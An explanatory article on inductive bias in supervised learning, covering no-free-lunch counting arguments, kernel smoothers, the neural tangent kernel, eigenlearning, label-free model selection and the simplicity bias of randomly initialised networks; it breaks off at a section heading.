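# Inductive bias and unsupervised learning inside supervised learners: why trained models do not learn just any function that fits the data

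## What a labelled training set leaves undecided

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from examples that each pair an input (a photograph, a sentence, a row of measurements) with the right answer, called a target or label. Training adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The examples determine what the rule should do only on the inputs they contain, yet trained models often give sensible answers on other inputs too. Those answers depend on the learner's inductive bias, which is anything that makes it prefer some of the rules that fit its examples over others.

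*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of a classifier (a rule that sorts inputs into categories) that predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. It uses three features that one can check before eating: temperature (hot or cold), colour (bright or dull) and smell (reeking or not). That makes eight kinds of bowl. An *input-output function* assigns an answer to each of the eight, whatever weights or program compute it, so there are 2^8 = 256 such functions. The training examples are bowls already eaten, each labelled "tasty" or "not tasty". The *training loss* measures how far a model's outputs are from the labels on those bowls. It could be the share of wrong answers, though neural networks mostly train on smoother measures that also take account of how confident each answer was. A fit is *perfect* when the training loss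 is as low as it can go.

Suppose the training examples cover six of the eight kinds of bowl, and none of the six was tasty. The two missing kinds are both hot and bright, and only one of them reeks. Four of the 256 functions agree with all six labels, and they differ only on the two missing kinds. Most people would guess "not tasty" for both, but the other three functions fit the six labels equally well.

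To find out how a model does on inputs outside its training set, practitioners set some labelled examples aside and test the model on these *held-out* data. Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so the test mostly measures how the model does on inputs similar to those it was trained on. In the oatmeal example, most held-out bowls would be of a kind already in the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore distinguish the error over all inputs, the standard measure in learning theory, from the error over unseen inputs alone.

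The problem is even harder under a *distribution shift*, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. For example, the kitchen might change its recipe in winter, so that every bowl is now hot and bright. A good held-out score is weak evidence of how a model will behave after such a shift. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately created a shift for 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models classified strings of parentheses, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. But on a kind of string excluded from the training set, some models checked whether the parentheses nested properly, while others checked only whether there were as many opening parentheses as closing ones.

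### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit a training set when the possible inputs and outputs are finite in number. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs, with m smaller than n. Then exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with the training set. At any unseen input, each of the k possible outputs comes from exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions.

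A function that fits the training data must match the labels on the m seen inputs, but on each of the other n−m inputs it can take any of k values, independently of the rest. So k^(n−m) functions fit. Fixing the answer on one unseen input leaves n−m−1 free inputs, and so k^(n−m−1) functions, whichever answer is fixed. Therefore 1/k of the fitting functions give each answer. In the oatmeal example, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 6, so four functions fit, and for either missing bowl, two of them give each answer.

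Ebtekar and colleagues work through a larger case. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, so n = k = 19. The learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does 0 map to? There are 19^16 functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and for each of the nineteen possible answers about 15 quintillion of them give that answer. Nearly everyone says 0, because f(x) = x is the obvious rule. But consider

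f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with the result reduced to its remainder after division by 19.

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this function fits the three observations as well as the first function does. At 0 it gives (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which leaves a remainder of 9.

Calling the second function contrived and the first natural is itself an inductive bias, even though the second is a cubic tailored to the data and the first belongs to the small family of straight lines. That family has 19^2 = 361 members in this arithmetic, and Ebtekar and colleagues give another family of 361 functions, those of the form x^3 − 4x^2 + ax + b, which contains the cubic but not f(x) = x. Learning theory guarantees that a member of a small family that fits a random sample well will probably do about as well on fresh data from the same source, but it doesn't determine which small family to choose. If the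 truth is the straight line, the first family works and the second mostly fails even to fit the sample, and the reverse holds if the truth is the cubic.

A learner with no preference among the functions that fit its training data picks one uniformly at random. At an unseen input, it is equally likely to give each of the k possible answers, so it is right with probability 1/k, no better than guessing, whatever the true function is. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior over functions*, which assigns a probability to each input-output function before any data arrive, and then rules out the functions that the data contradict. If the prior is uniform, the remaining functions are still equally probable, so each answer at an unseen input also has probability 1/k.

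Adding a held-out test does not help the learner without preferences. It could keep drawing fitting functions until one passed the test, but that function would still be a random draw on every input outside the training and test sets. Passing would also take a great many draws, since with nineteen possible answers and ten held-out inputs, a random fitting function passes with probability one in 19^10. So when a real network passes a long held-out test at the first attempt, luck is not a plausible explanation, and the network must have had a bias that suited the task.

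Results of this type are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. In the best-known version, which is much stronger, every learner, with or without preferences, scores at chance level on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible true functions with equal weight. In the oatmeal case, any classifier a learner returns is right about both missing bowls in one of the four remaining possibilities, about only one of them in two others, and about neither in the last. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by some computer scientists, that all learning algorithms are equally good. That conclusion rests on the equal weighting, for which they see no motivation and which they regard as in effect an assumption that learning is impossible. They do accept that "every data-only learning procedure must possess some inductive bias", but they do not consider this a defect. Many standard methods take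 as input both the data and a set of assumptions chosen for the problem, and one can fairly ask only that they do well relative to those assumptions.

A learner needs an inductive bias to generalise, but having one is far from enough, since even a preference for cubics is a bias. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory material on AI safety, gives an example of a poor one. Someone logs their energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The resulting curve is passable between the points, but beyond them it typically rises or falls forever, however much more data the person logs, whereas real energy levels go up and down.

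### Where a network's bias comes from

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. These factors include the network's *architecture*, which fixes how its many adjustable values, called weights, combine with an input to produce an output. They also include the initial weights, which are usually random, the order of the training examples, and the *optimiser*, the procedure that changes the weights in small steps to lower the training loss. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) adds the choice of loss, when training stops, and regularisation, meaning extra pressure towards, for example, small weights.

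Architecture is the source of inductive bias that people usually think of first. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, need fewer pictures to learn a classification task than networks without that structure. Large networks can memorise even random labels, so architecture rarely rules out a function, but it makes some functions easier to learn than others. Even small changes to it can matter. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the activation functions in small transformers. These are the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate values. They tuned the curves on one dataset, froze them, and trained new models from scratch, over 6,000 in all, with only 128 numbers carried over from the tuning. Curves tuned for a dataset improved learning on that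 dataset in all seven cases, but curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether the gains persist in large ones.

Initial weights can matter as much as architecture. Bencomo and colleagues compared four architectures on learning a concept (such as "red and not striped") from a handful of examples. With five examples and random initial weights, accuracy ranged from about 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were shown as pictures or as strings of bits. The range rose to 82% to 86% after meta-learning, which trains the starting weights on many similar tasks so that a new task needs only a step or so of adjustment. They also cite an earlier language experiment in which a network with meta-learned weights learned a new linguistic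 rule from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary initial weights needed roughly 20,000. Even with meta-learned weights, every architecture failed badly on tasks far from those used in meta-learning.

The loss of a neural network has many low points. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that different optimisers end in different ones, so the choice of optimiser affects more than the speed of training. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. The network forgot less of the earlier versions with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changes to different weights interact, than with SGD or AdamW, two common optimisers that do not. Its *representation*, the numbers that a network computes from an input in its inner layers,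 also occupied fewer dimensions with Shampoo, even when the initial weights were identical. Pascanu and colleagues present such cases as closer to thought experiments than to a systematic test, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it usually is.

Data order and earlier training are hard to classify under a definition that contrasts bias with data. The order of the examples can reasonably count as bias, because it is not a fact about any one example. Earlier training does consist of data, but not the data of the present task. When a developer fine-tunes a trained model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset, everything the model retains from the first round of training acts as bias in the second.

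Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how differently models trained on the same examples can generalize. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, identified only by code names, without coordinates. The models differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the data, and their final losses lay within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere. The median model reached 89% accuracy on held-out questions of that sort, but accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. The advantage of a good set of initial weights did not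 carry over to a different data order, nor that of a good data order to different initial weights, so the two act jointly. When Yang and Park trained a poor model to copy a good model's internal representation, and continued this during fine-tuning, its accuracy on mixed questions rose to about 28%. Copying the good model's outputs instead left it at about 7%.

Some things about a network are less sensitive to chance. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training a language model. The broad pattern stayed much the same when only the initial weights or only the data order changed, apart from one anomalous run. The broad course of training can repeat from run to run even when answers on unfamiliar combinations differ.

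Earlier training cannot be the only source of inductive bias, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with the same counting argument. They treat each past problem as one observation and the next problem as the unseen input, and every possible next problem is again consistent with equally many histories. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each hard-wired with one function on the numbers 0 to 18. A creature survives a day only if its function maps that day's number to itself. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors map those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one in nineteen of these survivors will survive a fourth day with a new number. Some preference must therefore be present from the start, and their candidate is universal induction, which prefers short programs.

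### Labels from outside and targets from the data

The inputs in a labelled training set have a structure of their own, which a learner may pick up without being taught it. *Supervised* learning uses targets supplied from outside the inputs, such as a person's verdict on each bowl. *Unsupervised* learning looks for structure in the inputs without such targets. For example, it might group bowls by their features without using any verdict on their taste. *Self-supervised* learning predicts one part of the input from another part.

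Language models learn mostly in this last way. Their training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This has the form of supervised learning, with an input (the text so far), a target (the token that came next), and a loss that measures the difference between the prediction and the target. But the target comes from the same text as the input, so no one has to label anything. The counting argument applies unchanged, because a model in use will be given passages that its training text never contained.

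The line between supervised and unsupervised learning is less clear than the definitions suggest. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, points out that a standard textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville already counts learning as supervised when the targets were collected automatically. He also notes that the computer scientist Yann LeCun presented similar ideas as "predictive learning" in 2016 and as "self-supervised learning" in 2019. In his view, all these methods are rebranded supervised learning, and learning without any supervision or bias is an illusion. He is right that the methods have the same form, but the distinction is still useful because the source of the targets affects how much of a model's knowledge comes from human judgement and how much comes from regularities in the inputs.

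This raises three questions about trained networks. What is their inductive bias, given that they must have one? How much of what they learn comes from the labels, and how much from the inputs? What does a perfect fit to the training data guarantee about their outputs on other inputs?

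## Mathematical results: how similarity between inputs determines predictions

For many learning methods, the inductive bias is a measure of how similar any two inputs are. The learner gives a new input an answer close to the labels of the training inputs most similar to it. Two learners that measure similarity differently can therefore fit the same labels perfectly and still disagree on new inputs. In the simplest of these methods, one can calculate the disagreement exactly.

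### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

Suppose a training set has n inputs x_1, ..., x_n with numerical labels y_1, ..., y_n. A *smoother* is a model whose prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of those labels:

f(x) = s_1(x) y_1 + s_2(x) y_2 + ... + s_n(x) y_n.

The weight s_i(x) measures how similar x is to the i-th training input under the given method. The k-nearest-neighbours method, for example, averages the labels of the k training inputs closest to x, so each of those inputs gets weight 1/k and the others get zero. A decision tree is also a smoother, because it divides the input space into regions and averages the labels within each region. A random forest is a smoother too, because it averages many trees.

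Nearest-neighbour weights depend only on the inputs, so the method is a *linear smoother*, and doubling every label doubles every prediction. A tree normally uses the labels to decide where to cut, so changing a label can also change the weights. Statisticians call such a model a *nonlinear smoother*.

Kernel regression is the linear smoother that theorists have studied most closely in connection with neural networks. A *kernel* K(x, x′) is a function that gives a number for how similar two inputs are to the learner. Kernel regression looks for a function of the form

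f(x) = a_1 K(x, x_1) + ... + a_n K(x, x_n)

that matches all the labels. This gives n equations for the n unknown coefficients. If **K** is the table of similarities between training inputs, written as a matrix, the equations are **K**a = y, and so a = **K**⁻¹y whenever the inverse exists. Substituting this back gives

f(x) = k(x) **K**⁻¹ y,

where k(x) is the row of similarities between x and each training input. The row k(x)**K**⁻¹ contains the weights s_1(x), ..., s_n(x), and no label appears in it.

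A learner is trained on two inputs, A with label +1 and B with label −1. Each has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the other, so **K** is the identity matrix and drops out of the formula. The weights at a new input C are therefore C's similarities to A and B. If those are 0.8 and 0.1, the prediction is 0.8 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.7. A second learner, whose kernel gives C a similarity of 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B, predicts −0.7. Both learners fit the training data perfectly, with outputs of +1 at A and −1 at B, but they put C in opposite classes.

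When the training inputs resemble each other, the inverse matrix corrects for the overlap. If A and B have similarity 0.5 and C's similarities to them stay at 0.8 and 0.1, the weights at C become 1.0 for A and −0.4 for B, and the prediction rises to +1.4. B's weight is negative because C resembles B less than one would expect, given how strongly C resembles A and how much A resembles B. A kernel that gives zero for any two different inputs predicts 0 at every unseen input, whatever the labels, so it corresponds to the learner without preferences in the counting argument.

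Practitioners often add a *ridge penalty*, a positive number δ, to each diagonal entry of **K**, which makes predictions less sensitive to errors in the labels. The weights are then k(x)(**K** + δI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. With δ = 1, the prediction at C in the first example shrinks from +0.7 to +0.35. The output at A shrinks from 1 to 0.5, so the model no longer fits the training labels exactly.

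Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, give a similar example with curves fitted to ten points from a noisy sine wave. They used a Gaussian kernel, for which similarity falls smoothly with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth. They tried three bandwidths without a ridge penalty, so all three curves pass through all ten points. For two inputs 0.1 apart, the similarity is 0.997 at the widest bandwidth, 0.82 at the middle one and practically zero at the narrowest. Only the middle bandwidth gives a reasonable curve between the points. The widest makes the curve swing far beyond the data, and the narrowest makes it drop to zero between neighbouring points. The effective number of parameters, a standard measure of model complexity, is ten for all three curves, so it does not distinguish the good curve from the bad ones.

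### A fixed budget of learnability

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, work out which functions a given kernel learns easily. A kernel splits functions into components φ_1, φ_2, ..., rather as one can split a sound into pure tones:

K(x, x′) = λ_1 φ_1(x) φ_1(x′) + λ_2 φ_2(x) φ_2(x′) + ...

The number λ_i, called an eigenvalue, determines how much the i-th component contributes to similarity. Simon and colleagues measure how well a kernel learns a target function by training it on labels from that function, then averaging the product of the target and the prediction over all inputs. They call this average the target's *learnability*. If the target is scaled so that its average square is 1, the learnability of a component ranges from 0 (the learner has learned none of it) to 1 (the learner has learned all of it).

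Their central theorem is a conservation law for any complete set of orthogonal functions, meaning functions that do not overlap and can be combined to build every other function. The learnabilities of these functions add up to exactly n, the number of training examples, when there is no ridge penalty, and to less than n when there is one.

The proof is short when the possible inputs are finite in number and equally likely. The functions that are each nonzero at a single input then form a complete orthogonal set. If a function's nonzero input is in the training set, kernel regression reproduces the value there and the learnability is 1. If not, all the training labels are zero, so the prediction is zero everywhere and the learnability is 0. The total is therefore n, the number of training inputs. Because predictions depend linearly on labels, this total is the trace of a linear map, which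 is the same for every complete orthogonal set.

In the oatmeal example, with eight kinds of bowl and six of them tasted, the learnabilities of the eight functions in a complete orthogonal set sum to six for every kernel. Changing the kernel can therefore make some of these functions more learnable only by making others less so. Simon and colleagues regard this as a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem because it requires averaging over only these eight functions, not all 256 possible functions.

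The law gives the total, and a second result gives the shares. The learnability of the i-th component is approximately

λ_i / (λ_i + c),

where, without a ridge penalty, c is the number that makes the learnabilities add up to n. As examples accumulate, c falls, and the learner picks up components with smaller and smaller eigenvalues.

For example, take four points spaced evenly around a circle and a kernel with eigenvalues 3, 1, 1 and 1/3. The first component has the same value at all four points, the next two each make one full wave around the circle, and the last alternates between +1 and −1. With two training examples, c = 1 and the learnabilities are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 2. If the kernel had a flat spectrum (four equal eigenvalues), each component would have a learnability of 0.5.

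The formula is approximate for a case this small, because its derivation replaces the kernel's components with independent Gaussian variables. Averaging the exact results over every pair of distinct training points gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which again sum to 2.

This kernel makes neighbouring points half as similar to each other as a point is to itself, and opposite points a quarter as similar. Suppose the two training examples are opposite points, both labelled +1. The kernel then predicts +0.8 at the two points in between. That is nearly right if the true function is constant, but badly wrong if it alternates, because the correct value there is then −1. The training data and the perfect fit to them are the same in both cases. Averaged over all pairs of training points, the squared error on the alternating function is about 1.29, compared with 0.5 for the flat kernel and 1 for a model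 that always predicts zero. A mismatched bias can therefore be worse than learning nothing. Simon and colleagues derive this effect more generally for components with small eigenvalues. They suggest that such calculations could supply toy problems for AI safety research, in which a kernel learns either the desired function or an undesirable but simpler one.

"Simpler" here means easier for the kernel to learn, and a function that is easy to describe in words can still be hard for the kernel. For example, the parity function indicates whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. Simon and colleagues prove that it is very hard to learn for every rotation-invariant kernel, a class that includes the kernels of standard fully connected networks. With d bits (d odd), such a kernel needs at least 2^(d−1) × (1 − √ε) examples to bring the squared error down to ε. For 21 bits and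 an error of 0.25, that is at least about 524,000 examples.

Simon and colleagues also tested their formulas against trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. The networks learned synthetic functions or two-class versions of the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Predicted and measured errors agreed well, and in one experiment they still agreed at widths as small as 20 units. Simon and colleagues did not test larger datasets or more structured kernels, partly because of the computation required.

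### When a neural network is a smoother

It may seem odd that a theory of kernels should predict anything about neural networks, which do not have a kernel written into their design. The link comes from gradient descent, the usual training procedure. A training step on example x_i moves each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the output at x_i, multiplied by the remaining error there. The output at another input x changes as well, to the extent that the same weights affect it. Adding up the effect over all the weights θ_p gives

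Θ(x, x_i) = sum over p of (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) × (∂f(x_i)/∂θ_p).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave this quantity its name. Two inputs are similar under the neural tangent kernel, Θ, when the same weights influence the outputs at both. When training uses squared error and very small steps, the output at x changes at a rate proportional to the sum of Θ(x, x_i) × (y_i − f(x_i)) over the training examples.

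In general, this kernel is random at the start and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layers become infinitely wide, the initial kernel approaches a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the size of the initial weights, and that it stays constant throughout training. Training the network to the end on squared error then gives the kernel regression solution. If the network's outputs were zero before training, the trained network is a linear smoother with smoothing weights fixed in advance. Otherwise, the prediction formula has an extra term for the initial outputs.

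In the same theory, the error in a component of the training data with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt) with training time t, so components with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. At t = 1, about 5% of the initial error remains in a component with eigenvalue 3, and about 72% in one with eigenvalue 1/3. Stopping early therefore favours the same components as a ridge penalty.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the conditions the theorem requires. They include infinite width, independent random initial weights, a particular scaling of the layers, infinitesimally small steps, unlimited training time and "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. The account above also assumes squared error. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends it to classification losses, for which the trained network minimises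 the loss plus a penalty for moving away from its initial function. With these losses, the fitted values no longer depend linearly on the labels.

A tiny network shows what happens when the weights do move. Let each input have two features, u and v, and let the output be a_1 b_1 u + a_2 b_2 v, with four trainable weights. Its tangent kernel is

(a_1² + b_1²) u u′ + (a_2² + b_2²) v v′.

If all four weights start at 0.1, both brackets equal 0.02 and the two features count equally. Training the network on labels equal to u, with u and v uncorrelated in the data, increases a_1 and b_1 to 1, so the first bracket rises to 2 while the second shrinks towards zero. The similarity between two inputs then depends almost entirely on u. If the labels equalled v instead, the second bracket would grow and the first would shrink. In a very wide network, so many weights contribute to the output that each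 needs to change only slightly to fit the labels, and the kernel barely changes.

Networks of ordinary size behave more like the tiny one. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked how the kernels of standard image classifiers changed during training. To test the kernel at a given moment, they froze it and continued training. Within three or four passes through the data, the kernel had changed enough to outperform the initial one by a factor of three. Freezing it after 15% to 45% of the training time gave results as good as never freezing it.

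Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how test error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images and compared it with its own tangent kernels. Error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples, with exponent 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the kernel of the infinitely wide network and 0.185 for the kernel of the actual network before training. Ten times as much data cuts the network's error by about half, but the kernels' errors by only 39% and 35%, so the network's relative advantage grows with more data. The network kept its advantage over the infinite-width kernel at widths from 16 to 1,024 and under several changes to the optimiser.

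To see what the network had gained from training, Vyas and colleagues extracted its kernel afterward and used the kernel to fit 500 examples. The kernel did better the more data the network was trained on, up to about a million images. It also improved steadily through most of training, whereas earlier studies had suggested that it largely settles after a few passes through the data. Both Vyas and colleagues and the earlier studies found that real networks learn much of their measure of similarity from the data.

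The labels influence how the kernel changes. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that the kernel aligns more with the training target when the learning rate is large enough to keep training on the edge of instability. Its theoretical explanation mainly covers two-layer linear networks. Many theorists define feature learning as this change in the kernel, but *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that meaningful features can be defined even in the lazy regime, and that they evolve during training. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that each hidden unit changes less as width grows, while the units' combined change remains significant.

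A network whose kernel changes during training can still be a smoother. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) approximates each training step with the kernel at that step, then adds up the steps. For squared error, the final prediction is again a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term for the initial network. But the weights now depend on every kernel during training, and therefore on the labels, so the network is a nonlinear smoother. The approximation was tested on a network with layers 200 units wide, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. At small learning rates, its error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single approximation around the starting point.

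Whether the conservation law applies depends on this difference, because its proof requires predictions that depend linearly on the labels. A learner that adapts its similarities to the labels can exceed the limit. In the parity problem with 21 bits, for example, a learner can check every subset of bits for one whose parity matches all the labels. There are about two million subsets, and each random example rules out roughly half of the wrong ones, so 30 examples nearly always suffice. A kernel of the kind described above needs hundreds of thousands of examples. The search succeeds on all two million parity functions, which form a complete orthogonal set, so its total learnability is far above the limit of 30. The counting argument still applies to this learner, which has no general advantage on functions that are not parities.

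### Choosing the weights without the labels

A smoother's weights can depend on the inputs alone. In a paper presented at AISTATS 2026, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, Allerbo and Schön test how much a learner loses by choosing those weights without looking at the labels. They illustrate the idea with points that fall into four clusters. An unsupervised method first draws the borders between the clusters. The labels are then revealed and used to name each cluster, without moving the borders.

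Most models have settings, such as the bandwidth or the ridge penalty, which practitioners normally choose by checking predictions against held-out labels. Allerbo and Schön instead compare the variance of predictions at new inputs with the variance of the labels. The two should be about equal, since a model is probably too smooth if its predictions vary far less than the labels, and probably too erratic if they vary far more. They draw the new inputs from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training inputs, so generating them requires no labels.

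Averaging over random labels removes them from the comparison. If the labels were uncorrelated random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the prediction at x would have variance σ² × (s_1(x)² + ... + s_n(x)²). To match this to the variance of the labels, the squared weights must add up to 1 on average over the new inputs, a condition that involves only the weights. Most of the experiments use a similar condition, which compares a matrix of products of weights with the identity matrix.

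Neural networks need an extra step because their kernels change with the labels they train on. Allerbo and Schön therefore train each network on random labels and, at every step, use the current kernel to update a table of smoother weights. They use the matching of variances to decide when to stop, then multiply the table by the true labels to get the predictions. The trained network's own outputs would approximate the random labels, so the useful predictions are computed outside the network, from the recorded weights.

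They tested linear ridge regression, kernel ridge regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and neural networks with one hidden layer of 200 units on six real datasets, and a smoothing spline on synthetic data. They ran each real-data experiment ten times, with different samples of 500 training examples and 100 test examples. For the random forests, they grew the trees on random labels with default settings. The table gives median test scores, first for ordinary label-based training and then for label-free training. The score for the two image datasets is accuracy, where chance level is 0.10. For the others it is R², the share of the variation that the model explains, and always predicting the mean scores about 0.

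| Dataset | Linear ridge | Kernel ridge | Neural network | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | – | – | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 images | – | – | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.21 |
| Energy use in steel production | 0.98 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.82 |
| CPU run time | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.34 |
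| Superconductor temperature | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.51 |
| City power consumption | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.52 |

Linear regression and nearest neighbours lost almost nothing. The neural networks lost seven points on the digits and otherwise scored about as well as before, or slightly better. Kernel ridge regression usually stayed close to its earlier score but fell from 0.91 to 0.65 on CPU run time. Random forests did much worse on every dataset, which Allerbo and Schön attribute to how much trees rely on labels to decide where to split. The abstract's statement that all these models "perform similarly" without labels therefore overstates how well random forests did.

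A label-free version of generalised cross-validation, a standard way of choosing settings, scored at chance level throughout. Allerbo and Schön prove that for ridge regression this version always chooses infinitely strong smoothing. They also prove that for linear ridge regression, as the numbers of examples and features grow large together, their own criterion gives an expected error less than 2.45 times the best achievable. This holds if the signal is between 1 and 80 times as strong as the noise. Outside that range the ratio of the two errors can grow without limit, and one cannot estimate the strength of the signal without labels.

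Allerbo and Schön do not claim that their method outperforms label-based training, and they advise against leaving labels out in practice. They have no evidence that their criterion is optimal, and they only hypothesize that the best model can always be a weighted sum with label-free weights. For neural networks, the method requires a new kernel at every training step, and the user must supply in advance every input that will need a prediction. Because this takes so much computation, they used only 500 examples, which helps explain the low accuracy on images.

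The experiments show that labels can be unnecessary for choosing a useful measure of similarity, though the predictions still require them because every label enters the final sum. The neural-network comparison is also an easy test for the label-free approach, because it uses only 500 examples. Vyas and colleagues found that networks' advantage over fixed kernels grows with the amount of data, so with so few examples, little of the similarity measure would be learned from the labels anyway. When Allerbo and Schön trained the networks on zeros instead of random labels, the results were virtually identical, which suggests that the similarity measure came mostly from the architecture and the initial weights.

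### How far the theorems reach

Networks are equivalent to fixed kernels when their width is far greater than the number of training examples. Vyas and colleagues point out that nearly all practical networks fail to meet this condition, even when they have more than enough weights to fit their data. Large language models are an extreme case, since their layers are thousands of units wide but their training texts contain trillions of tokens. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, very wide networks eventually got worse as their error approached that of the kernel, so one cannot treat a practical network as a close approximation of an infinitely wide one.

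The theory is more useful once the measure of similarity is known. Simon and colleagues cite work in which equations like theirs accurately predicted the results of kernel regression with kernels taken from realistic image networks. But such a kernel can be extracted only after the network is trained, and no theorem discussed here predicts which similarities a large network will acquire from a given dataset. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) gives bounds on test error that also depend on the trained network, through how far its features can be compressed. These bounds do not assume infinite width or a fixed kernel.

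Distribution shift also limits the theory, because the error formulas of Simon and colleagues average over inputs from the same source as the training set. For a smoother with known weights, one can still calculate the prediction at an input from elsewhere, such as C in the first example. But whether that prediction is correct depends on the true function's value at C, which the labels of A and B do not determine.

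## What untrained networks compute, and what happens when that is changed

Kernel theory gives exact results for very wide networks. For small networks, researchers can measure inductive bias more directly by drawing the weights at random and recording which input-output function the untrained network computes. Over many draws, the share that produce a function f estimates its probability P(f). These probabilities make up the prior over functions for that architecture and weight distribution. Researchers can then test whether trained networks follow the prior, and whether their predictions change when the prior changes.

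### Which functions come up most often

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, sampled a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The units used ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Seven bits make 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each input, describes each function. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

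Some functions came up repeatedly, although even ten billion draws (the largest sample) would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if every function were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws. If the pattern continues down the whole ranking, which no sample could confirm, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution from which the weights were drawn had little effect.

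*Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that such a bias exists in the simplest network, the perceptron, which has no hidden layers and outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The proof assumes only that flipping the sign of any weight does not change the probability of drawing that set of weights. With n binary inputs, the number of input strings that the perceptron maps to 1 is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

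The two-input case shows why. Suppose the weights have sizes 2 and 1, and all four combinations of signs are equally likely. If both weights are positive, the perceptron outputs 1 on three of the four input strings. With +2 and −1 it does so on two, with −2 and +1 on one, and with two negative weights on none. Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same four counts, so each count has probability 1/4. Only one function outputs 0 everywhere, so its probability is the full 1/4, whereas the 1/4 for outputting 1 on exactly one string is split between two functions. With seven inputs, the all-zero function has probability 1/128, compared with 2^−128 if all functions were equally likely.

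The theorem shows a bias towards lopsided functions, which give nearly every input the same answer. That is a narrow kind of simplicity, since a function whose outputs alternate 0101... is also simple but has as many ones as zeros. In their samples, Mingard and colleagues often found a further bias towards simpler functions among those with the same number of ones, but they did not prove it. They did prove that adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions when the layers are infinitely wide.

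### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

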